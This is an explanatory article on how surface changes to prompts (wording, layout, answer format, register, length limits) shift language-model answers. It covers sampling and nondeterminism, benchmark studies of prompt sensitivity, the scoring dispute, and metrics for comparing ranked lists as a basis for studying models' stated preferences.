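# How wording, formatting and length limits change what language models answer, and what this means for the preferences they state

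## What it means to change only the surface of a request

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, so that it continues a user's question with an answer. The text it receives is called the *prompt*, which can include the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and standing instructions from whoever runs the service.

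A *surface change* alters a request's wording, layout or tone but not what the user is asking. Changing the instructions about the form of the reply also counts, provided the content requested stays the same. Users can reasonably expect the same answer after a surface change, but language models do not always give it. For example, a model's top recommendation may differ when one user asks for a paragraph and another asks for a bare list. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and most of the difficulty in studying it lies in deciding whether two requests ask the same question.

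### From prompt to answer

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply ends.

The picking is usually a weighted random draw, and, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting named *temperature* controls the weighting. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature *T* is

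$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature *T* = 1, the software samples each token according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens more likely to be picked, and at zero the software always picks the top token, which is called *greedy decoding*. In an experiment on travel destinations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures produced more distinct destinations in most settings and made the top five less stable.

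Users of the newest models often cannot change the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever a model reasons before it answers, and they cannot turn that reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit temperature for two models that always reason first. For these models, "the probability of answer A" has to mean the share of complete runs that end in A, which outsiders can estimate only by asking many times and counting.

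### How a small shift flips an answer

Suppose a model must choose between options A and B, and under one wording A has a probability of 52%. A rewording lowers that to 47%. Someone who draws 1,000 answers at temperature 1 should see about 520 As under the first wording and 470 under the second, which is hardly a change at all. Someone who uses greedy decoding sees A every time and then B every time. Temperatures in between exaggerate the shift to different degrees, as the formula implies:

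| Temperature | Share of A, first wording | Share of A, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 23% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

Greedy decoding can also hide a large effect. If a rewording lowers the probability of answer A from 95% to 55%, the greedy answer is still A, and a count of flips misses the change. Whether an answer flips therefore depends on how close the options' probabilities already were as well as on how much the rewording changed them. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare two entities, notes that even minor rephrasing can flip a pairwise preference, but a flip alone doesn't show whether the probabilities moved by five percentage points or fifty.

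In longer answers, changing one token can change the rest of the text, because the model computes each token from everything before it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which tiny numerical differences switch the greedy choice from "eggs" to "butter", after which the continuation may be entirely different.

### Repeat variation

In the eggs-and-butter case, the arithmetic differed between answers to the same prompt. Such differences are *repeat variation*. Random sampling is their most obvious source, but there are others.

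For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of the large Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

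The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last ones. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and the size depends on how busy the server happens to be. When the lab substituted routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies came out identical. (Speed suffered: in a separate test on a smaller model, the better of two deterministic versions took 42 seconds over work that normally took 26.)

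Errors this small should matter only when the top two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, and measurements support this. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a model with half a billion parameters on the same texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. *MarginGate* (2026) also found rare changes at near-ties, in work that covered models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

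On this scale, a split of 52 to 48 is a gap of about 0.08, the logarithm of 52/48. In the run just described, that gap would have been large enough to keep the choice from flipping. But in bfloat16, the coarser number format that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty treat as standard for deployment, the typical disturbance was also about 0.08, so a choice that close could flip even if the prompt stayed the same.

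Rare flips also add up over a long reply. Without the researchers' remedy, 53.8% of the model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Texts that differ often contain the same answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) swapped one component of the serving software for another that performs the same mathematical operation, and the text changed on 55.1% of 256 mathematics problems. The model answered 90.2% of the problems correctly with one component and 92.6% with the other. Rerunning with the same component changed fewer than 1% of the texts.

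Comparing two wordings requires repeated runs of each, and the comparison should be between what the answers contain, not their exact strings. The *wording effect* is the difference that remains after allowing for variation between runs of the same wording. Small effects take many runs to detect. With 100 runs per wording, a fall from 52% to 47% could easily be due to chance. A gap of that size reaches two standard errors only with roughly 800 runs per wording.

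### Four kinds of surface change

A *paraphrase* is a rewording that keeps the meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) applies the term to phrases, sentences and longer texts, however much their vocabulary and grammar differ. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases although they share no words. Deleting "not" from a sentence keeps nearly all the words but reverses the meaning, so the result is not a paraphrase. Whether two sentences are paraphrases often depends on context. "We met at the club" paraphrases "We met at the nightclub" only if the club was not a sports club. A true paraphrase of a question should leave the whole distribution of answers unchanged, not only the most common answer. If that answer's share fell from 95% to 55%, the distribution would have changed even though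 the same answer remained the most common.

*Input layout* covers spacing, capital letters, punctuation and the marks that separate one part of a prompt from another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes choices of this sort as purely spurious and keeps them apart from paraphrase. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) draws the line in a similar place, with stray spaces, random capitals and extra punctuation in one class and typing errors and paraphrases in others. Layout normally carries no content, so the answer should not change at all. (There are exceptions. Remove the line break between a quoted document and the question about it, and a reader may no longer know where the document ends.)

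*Answer format* is the form the reply must take, and how much of the answer should stay the same depends on what the format allows. "List only" removes the explanations but should leave the items and their order unchanged. "Be brief" permits omissions, but the least important material should go first. A format that limits length or forbids explanation is a *terse format*. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of needless refusals, separates format from phrasing by combining each of three phrasings of a classification task with each of three formats: free to explain, label only, and label only with an order to pick one of the options. The last format prevents a model that would have written "neither" in prose from giving that answer, so a difference between the two replies is not a sign of instability in that case.

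There may be no neutral baseline, even in a request that names no format. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables unless the developer specifies otherwise.

The fourth kind is a change of *register*, meaning the tone, formality or dialect of the request. A casual question may well get a casual reply, but the facts, the recommendations and their order should stay the same.

Real edits mix these kinds, so it is easy to attribute an effect to the wrong one. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined prompts that ask models to grade text, and coded them on six features, including register and the strictness of the format instruction ("strictly following this format" against "in the format:"). Stricter prompts at first seemed to go with better agreement between the grading models, but the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when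 the other coded features were held fixed.

### An invented example

Imagine a company that uses a model to answer customers' questions. A researcher asks the model what it would change about its deployment, meaning the conditions under which the company runs it, starting with the most important change. She asks this in four ways. The requests and replies below are made up.

| Version | Request | Content of the reply, in order |
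|---|---|---|
| Prose | What would you change about your deployment? Start with the most important change and explain in a few paragraphs. | Memory between conversations; clearer instructions from the company; a way to end abusive conversations |
| Bare list | What would you change about your deployment? List only, most important first. | Clearer instructions; memory; faster tools; a way to end abusive conversations |
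| One sentence | What would you change about your deployment? Answer in one sentence, most important change first. | Memory |
| Casual | hey, if you could change stuff about how they run you, what would it be? biggest thing first | A way to end abusive conversations; memory |

Compared with the prose reply, the one-sentence reply passes because it keeps the top item and only drops the rest. The bare list fails because its first two items are swapped and it includes a new one. The casual reply also fails, but the cause is harder to identify because the casual request changes the words as well as the tone.

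All of this rests on one reply per version, though. Suppose the researcher sends the prose request 20 more times, and memory comes first in 11 replies and clearer instructions in 9. Then the order at the top of the bare list is one that the prose request produces almost half the time, and she has no evidence yet that the format did anything to it. (Whether any such ordering amounts to a preference is a further matter.)

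### Where the definition gets difficult

Removing "most important first" from a request for a list changes the task, because the model no longer has to put the items in order of importance. "List the changes you would make" and "rank the changes you would make" look like paraphrases, but only the second requires a judgment about importance. A different order in reply to the first is therefore not an error, and anyone comparing orders has to ask for one in every version.

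Emphasis causes a subtler version of the same problem. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, kept the input and the output format fixed and varied only the instruction. In one task, models judged whether a first sentence supports a second, contradicts it or leaves it open, and the instruction was either neutral or stressed one of those relations. They report measurable changes in the models' judgments. An instruction to watch for contradictions changes more than the surface of the request, because it tells the model what to look for. Still, it doesn't change the correct label for each pair of sentences, so the models' answers can be checked against that label. The deployment question has no correct label. "What bothers you most about your deployment?" presupposes that something does, and a different reply to it might be consistent with the first reply.

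A casual tone may suggest that the user is young or new to a subject, and a good answer can take account of that. OpenAI offers developers a sample instruction to fit technical writing to the background knowledge that the user's prompt implies, so a beginner should get simpler words and more explanation. For some questions the substance may properly change too, as when the phrasing of a medical question suggests that a child is asking. But the researcher's "hey" seems irrelevant to what a model would change about its own deployment, so the items the model lists and their order should stay the same.

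A length limit can be an instruction to be brief, which leaves the model to decide what to cut, or a cap in the software, which stops the reply after a set number of tokens and can make the task impossible. Verma gave one model 1,319 school mathematics problems under a series of caps. With 1,024 tokens, the model scored 93.18%. With 256, it scored 51.55%, and the cap cut off 59.2% of the replies. With eight, it scored 0.08%, because almost no reply had reached its answer.

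An instruction to answer in one sentence can do similar damage if it leaves the model no room to write out working it needs. Models that reason before they reply should be less affected by the instruction, since they do the working outside the visible answer, but they are more exposed to the cap. In Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning counts towards the limit, and Anthropic warns that a small limit can run out before the model has produced any answer text. If the researcher set such a limit to enforce her one-sentence version, she could get an empty reply and learn nothing about what the model would change.

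## Measuring how far wording and layout change marked answers

Unlike the deployment question, a test question has a correct answer that stays the same when the wording changes. If a model's marks change, the cause must be the wording, repeat variation or the scoring. Researchers mostly use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report *accuracy*, the share of questions a model gets right.

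### Spread, worst case and shares of variance

The simplest measure is the *spread*, the accuracy under the best wording minus the accuracy under the worst. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define it for prompt formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a data set $\mathcal{D}$ as

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i, \mathcal{D})$$

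*Worst-case accuracy* can mean the accuracy under the single worst wording or, more strictly, the share of questions the model gets right under every wording.

Suppose a model answers four questions under two wordings, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
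| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | |

The marks for questions 3 and 4 changed between the two wordings, but accuracy is 50% under both, so the spread is zero and comparing only the accuracies would miss the change. Only question 1 was right under both wordings, so worst-case accuracy in the strict sense is 25%.

A split of the variance brings out the changes that cancelled. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, write $Y$ for the mark, $D$ for the question and $P$ for the wording, and divide the variance of the marks into an item part and a prompt part:

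$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D])}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

The item part is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard, and the prompt part is large when the same question earns different marks under different wordings. In the table, half of the eight marks are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item part is the variance of the question averages (1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5), which is 0.125. The variance within each question is 0 for questions 1 and 2 and 0.25 for questions 3 and 4. The prompt part is the average of these four variances, which is also 0.125, so half of the total variance comes from the wording.

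If question 4 had gone the same way as question 3, right under wording 1 and wrong under wording 2, the accuracies would be 75% and 25%, a spread of 50 points. The prompt part would still be half, because it counts changes in either direction, while the spread measures only the overall difference in accuracy between wordings.

The prompt part's share of the variance can mislead when a model gets nearly everything right. If a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly under both wordings and the other four correctly under only one, the prompt part is 51% of the variance, even though the wording affected only four questions. In the table, the share was almost the same, but the wording affected half the questions.

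The table also has a less obvious problem. Its four pairs of marks are the four possible results of tossing a coin twice, and a model that guessed at random, whatever the wording, would produce each pair equally often. Only repeated runs can tell such repeat variation from a wording effect. Let $R$ stand for the run, $\bar{Y}_{DP}$ for a question's average mark over all runs of one wording, and $\bar{Y}_D$ for its average over all wordings and runs. The variance then has three parts:

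$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D(\bar{Y}_D)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(\bar{Y}_{DP})]}_{\text{wording effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,P}[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y)]}_{\text{repeat variation}}$$

With one run per wording, the last two parts merge.

Chance also affects the spread, because the spread depends on the two most extreme results. If wording had no effect and repeat variation typically moved each accuracy by one percentage point, the best of ten wordings would still beat the worst by about three points on average, and the best of a hundred would beat the worst by about five. A spread therefore means little without the number of wordings and the number of questions.

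### Early results

Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote a grammar of plausible formats, which differ in details such as whether a label like "Passage" is in capitals, whether a colon or a dash follows it, and whether a line break or a pair of bars separates it from the next field. They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and tested models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The prompts contained one or five worked examples (*few-shot* prompting).

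The median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread highlighted was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) In one task with four possible answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons probably made the model favour an option that was seldom correct.

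A format that suited one model often did poorly with another, and the effects of small edits were hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two small edits in succession, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. A search for the best format therefore can't work by gradual improvement. Their program, FormatSpread, instead keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each format, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's estimate. It uses half of its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

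With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The two models' figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers scored GPT-3.5 on the text it wrote and Llama 2 on the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers. This difference in scoring later became the main subject of a dispute.

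In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of instructions. They had GPT-3.5 write an average of more than 200 paraphrases for each of 25 tasks, removed those that strayed from the task, and ran up to 16 models on the rest. They then used Kendall's *W* to measure whether the models ranked in the same order under every instruction. *W* equals 1 if the order never changes and approaches 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks.

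Some pairs of instructions gave nearly opposite results. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another. But 175 instructions make about 15,000 pairs, and each accuracy was measured on 100 questions, so the most extreme reversals are partly due to chance. The same caution applies to single-word edits. When "lacks" replaced "excludes", accuracy fell by an average of 28 points for one version of Google's Flan-T5 and rose by 46 for a larger version, but that task can have at most 26 different questions, one for each letter. The moderate values of *W* are better evidence because they use all the instructions, not just the worst pair.

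Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize a model's accuracy across instructions depends on what the summary is for. A company that will build one fixed instruction into a product can look for the model with the highest accuracy on its best instruction. The average over instructions is a better measure of how well a model handles varied phrasing.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with subjects from history to mathematics, scores varied with the separator by 18.3 points for a Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen model and 29.4 for a Gemma model, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers could put any of the models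 they compared at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator.

GPT-4o had the widest spread, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average over the 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which would fall below six without the question mark. The 45-point range therefore overstates how much GPT-4o's score typically varies with the separator. The finding also covers only prompts that contain worked examples, which many ordinary requests don't.

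### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* appeared in March 2026, and its authors revised it in October. Their software takes an existing benchmark, alters the prompts and runs the test again. The main results cover eight models, six multiple-choice benchmarks and 15 alterations in four groups:

- Word-level changes: typing errors, deleted common words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, words joined together and words split in two.
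- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation: an added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase: rewordings by GPT-4o that change the vocabulary, change the grammar or follow no set rule.

Not all of these are strictly surface changes, since a persona adds content. The typing errors are also frequent, because by default each word has a 50% chance of getting one. Still, the original correct answer nearly always remained correct. GPT-5 compared 2,400 questions with versions altered in the four riskiest ways and found five in which crucial information was lost or changed, for instance where a split had broken up "greater than". Its judgments matched those of human experts 94% of the time.

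The table shows each model's average accuracy on the unaltered benchmarks and how many percentage points it lost under the most damaging alteration in each group. All figures are for prompts without worked examples. The word-level group contains six alterations and each of the other groups contains three, so the word-level group was more likely to include a very damaging one.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
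|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
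| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrasing changed scores little, and the two Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on paraphrased questions. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

GPT-5 is the exception. Paraphrasing lowered its score by 5.66 points, compared with 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.5. The loss varied widely between the six benchmarks, and resampling them gives a 95% interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points for GPT-5 and 0 to 1.49 for Claude. GPT-5's losses were also oddly similar across alterations. Ten very different ones, from spaces around punctuation to a complete change of grammar, all lowered its score from 74% to between 68.3% and 70.4%, while the three kinds of padding left it close to 74%. If wording were the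 whole explanation, such different changes should have had more varied effects. Memorisation of the original questions could produce roughly this pattern, and so could slightly different test conditions in some of the runs. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases, including cases where only two neighbours swapped places. The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0.94 when one pair of neighbours among the six has swapped. Spaces around punctuation left the average correlation at 0.91, slightly below the figure for one swap. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the order much more, lowering the average to between 0.63 and 0.67.

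The prompt part accounted for about half of the variance in marks for most of the open-weight models, and for a smaller share, still above a quarter, for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the prompt part also includes variation between runs of the same prompt. The researchers ran each altered prompt only once, so it is unknown how often a plain rerun would have changed the ranking. They set the temperature to zero for Claude Opus 4.5, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. The variation was large in *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026), which ran every prompt five times on four older models and got more than one answer in 42.3% of cases.

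Two smaller experiments tested combined alterations and code writing. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in succession to MMLU questions, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B fell by as much as 45%, and the order of the alterations mattered. In the coding test, word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% because the model copied the broken words into its programs, which then failed to run. This drop is stronger evidence of copying than of misunderstanding, since a program with a split variable name can still follow the right logic.

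### The dispute over scoring

Most of these studies used software to decide whether an answer was correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this software, not the model, caused much of the instability that earlier studies reported.

Rigid matching can fail in a simple way. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of questions whatever the format. Under one format, the software can read all of its replies. Under another, the model puts half of its answers in a form that the software doesn't recognise, and the software marks them wrong. Measured accuracy is

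$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of replies the software can read} \times \text{accuracy among those replies}$$

so it falls from 80% to 40%, and the spread is 40 points even though the model's knowledge never changed.

Scoring by probability avoids unreadable replies, but it can record an answer the model would not have given. The software takes the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and picks the one most likely to come next in the text. If the wording leads the model to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", all four letters are unlikely to come first, and their ranking may have little to do with the option the model would go on to name.

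Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers by the usual methods where available and also with a *model judge*, a second language model that reads the reply and the correct answer and decides whether they match. The scoring method sometimes greatly changed how much accuracy varied across templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and half a point with the judge.

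Rankings also became steadier when a judge scored the answers. Under probability scoring, relabelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the order of four models on ARC-Challenge. Across all templates, the average rank correlation for those four models was 0.30 with probability scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the rankings remained unstable. On a set of mathematics problems, software that simplified expressions and recognised different ways of writing the same result did as well as the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

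A lenient judge might hide real differences, so the researchers also had people mark 600 answers per benchmark, and their marks largely agreed with the judge's. For 73% of the questions, the answers under all 12 templates got the same mark, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, the mark changed under at least one template. On GPQA Diamond, it changed for 48% of the questions. Accuracy can have a standard deviation of only half a point despite such changes, just as it had a spread of zero in the table of four questions.

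Their human marks can even be put on the same scale as the *Brittlebench* results. They report agreement between templates as Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when all templates lead to the same marks and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For right-or-wrong marks under *n* wordings, kappa converts directly into the prompt part's share of the variance:

$$\text{share} = \frac{n-1}{n}(1-\kappa)$$

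In the four-question table, kappa is 0 and wording's share of the variance is one half, as before. With 12 templates, the reported kappa of 0.81 for all benchmarks together gives a share of 17%, and 0.67 for GPQA Diamond gives 30%. People marked these answers, so rigid matching can't be the cause, but each template was run only once, so some of the share may be variation between runs. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since wording accounts for a noticeable share of the variance in both. *Brittlebench* finds a larger share in many models, using harsher alterations.

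Mehta's study shows how much of a spread unreadable answers can produce. It put the same questions in five *wrappers*, which are templates that mainly set the answer format. One asked for the answer alone and another for JSON, a standard layout for data that programs exchange. Mehta measured the spread in accuracy beside the spread in the share of replies that the software could read:

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable replies |
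|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

When the wrapper asked for JSON, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with code-block markers, although the instruction ruled out such formatting. The software could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 with the share of replies the software could read.

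Part of that correlation follows from the scoring rule, because unreadable answers count as wrong and accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of readable replies. The set-up also made unreadable replies more likely, since Mehta capped replies at 24 tokens, which left little room for the reasoning that one wrapper requested before the answer. Even so, the figures for Phi-4 leave little doubt that a model can score close to zero on a test for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

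Whether a reply that software can't read counts as the model's failure depends on the purpose of the test. If a program has to use the reply, a model that ignores the required layout has failed. Studies of a model's preferences instead aim to find out what the model would answer, which may be clear to a human reader from the same reply. These studies therefore need to record such replies separately from changes of answer.

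*Brittlebench* settles only part of this dispute. It let models reason freely and asked them to put the final letter in a marked field, which the software read. This is less strict than requiring the whole reply to match. But the paper doesn't report how often the letter was missing, and some scores suggest that it often was. With worked examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%. Guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25%, so many of the model's replies probably contained no readable answer.

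Unreadable answers may also have inflated the losses measured for Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate experiment, the researchers left out every question from which they couldn't extract an answer, and three of the word-level alterations together lowered the model's score by 2.79 points. In the main results, the same three alterations lowered it by an average of 5.1 points. The two figures also seem to weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may explain only some of the gap. On clean paraphrases, at least, *Brittlebench* supports Hua and colleagues, since each of the six open-weight models lost less than 1.2 points.

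### Size and reasoning

Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to wording and layout. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in every size of Llama 2, and neither extra worked examples nor training to follow instructions removed them. In the separator study, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved Llama 3.1's accuracy but not its stability. On a test of common sense, the spread grew from 29.1 to 40 points, according to Su and colleagues.

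*Brittlebench* found a clearer benefit from size, though it varied with the alteration. Averaged over the four groups, the loss fell from 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5.7 for the 70B version. Qwen 3 lost 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. The loss rose at 8 billion because that model was especially sensitive to quotation marks. Size helped least with word-level changes. Llama 3.1 lost 9.4 points at 8B and 7.1 at 70B, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than either, still lost 6.5.

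In Mehta's comparison, the largest model was by far the most stable, but the smallest, Mistral 7B, came second. The comparison used one model from each of four families, so the ordering may reflect how each company trained its model to follow formatting instructions.

Reasoning before the answer might help, since a model could first restate a garbled question to itself. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, so its results don't test this. The closest test is a separate experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, which compared direct answers with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 92.0% to 93.0%. The accuracy loss from the three word-level alterations shrank only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the written reasoning a little lower when the question contained errors, and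 lower-rated reasoning more often ended in a wrong answer. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the errors have not damaged the reasoning itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both commercial models in the study.

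## Changes in the items and order of lists

Two lists can differ in their items, order and length, whereas a test answer is either right or wrong. In the invented deployment example, all three changed between the prose reply and the bare list, which swapped the first two of three items and added a fourth, "faster tools". A single score would not show which of these had changed, so researchers measure them separately.

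### Measuring overlap and order

Comparing lists requires deciding which items count as the same. "Memory between conversations" and "remembering what users told me last week" probably do. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists, splits this decision into two steps. Software first pairs items in the model's list with items in the correct list to maximize the total word overlap. A second language model then judges whether each pair matches. Order doesn't affect the pairing, and human annotators separately record which questions need an ordered answer.

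*Jaccard overlap* is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of different items in the two lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two deployment replies contain four different items in total and share three of them, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.75. The measure also falls when one list is simply shorter. Five items taken from a list of ten have a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 with the full list. Dividing the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list gives the *overlap coefficient*, which is 1 in this example. A low Jaccard overlap with a high overlap coefficient therefore points to a difference in length.

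*Kendall's tau* measures order. It takes every pair of items that both lists contain and checks whether the two lists put the pair in the same order. With $n$ shared items and $R$ reversed pairs,

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2R}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The lists ABCDE and BACED contain the same five items, which make ten pairs. Two of those pairs are reversed, A and B, and D and E, so tau is 1 − 2 × 2/10 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1, an exact reversal gives −1, and unrelated orders average 0. In the deployment example, one of the three shared pairs is reversed, so tau is 0.33. The item "faster tools" is left out of the calculation because it appears in only one list.

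Tau treats a swap at the bottom of a list like a swap at the top, although a reader may care only about the top. *Rank-biased overlap* gives the top more weight. If $A_d$ is the share of items that the first $d$ places of both lists have in common, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The number $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight falls down the list. It works like the chance that a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next. The table uses $p = 0.8$ and assumes full agreement beyond the fifth place.

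| Compared with ABCDE | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCED | 1 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| BACDE | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| BACED | 2 | 0.6 | 0.77 |

### Why a new order need not mean new priorities

The *Plackett–Luce model* describes a list as a series of weighted random draws. Each item has a fixed weight, and the chance that it comes next is its weight divided by the total weight of the items still left. Suppose A to E have the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The chance of the order ABCDE is

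$$\frac{5}{15}\times\frac{4}{10}\times\frac{3}{6}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{1} \approx 0.044$$

The most likely order is the one that matches the weights, but it appears only about 4.4% of the time. A comes first in a third of the lists. Two lists drawn from these weights are identical less than 2% of the time, and the average tau between them is 0.16. ABCDE and BACED have a tau of 0.6, so they are more alike than two typical lists drawn from the same unchanged priorities.

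Suppose a rewording reversed the weights, so that E had 5 and A had 1. The average tau between a list from before the rewording and a list from after it would be about −0.15. Tau varies far more than that from pair to pair, so nobody could detect even this complete reversal of priorities from one list of each kind.

Counting how often one item comes before another across many lists works better. A comes before E in 83% of lists, and nine lists should be enough to put that figure two standard errors away from 50%. A comes before B in only 56%, so establishing that A outranks B to the same standard takes about 320 lists.

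Language models also write lists one item at a time, usually with random sampling, so the statistical model is a reasonable first approximation. It isn't exact, because the items already written can change the chances of later ones, and the order would hardly vary at temperature zero.

### Repeated requests for recommendations

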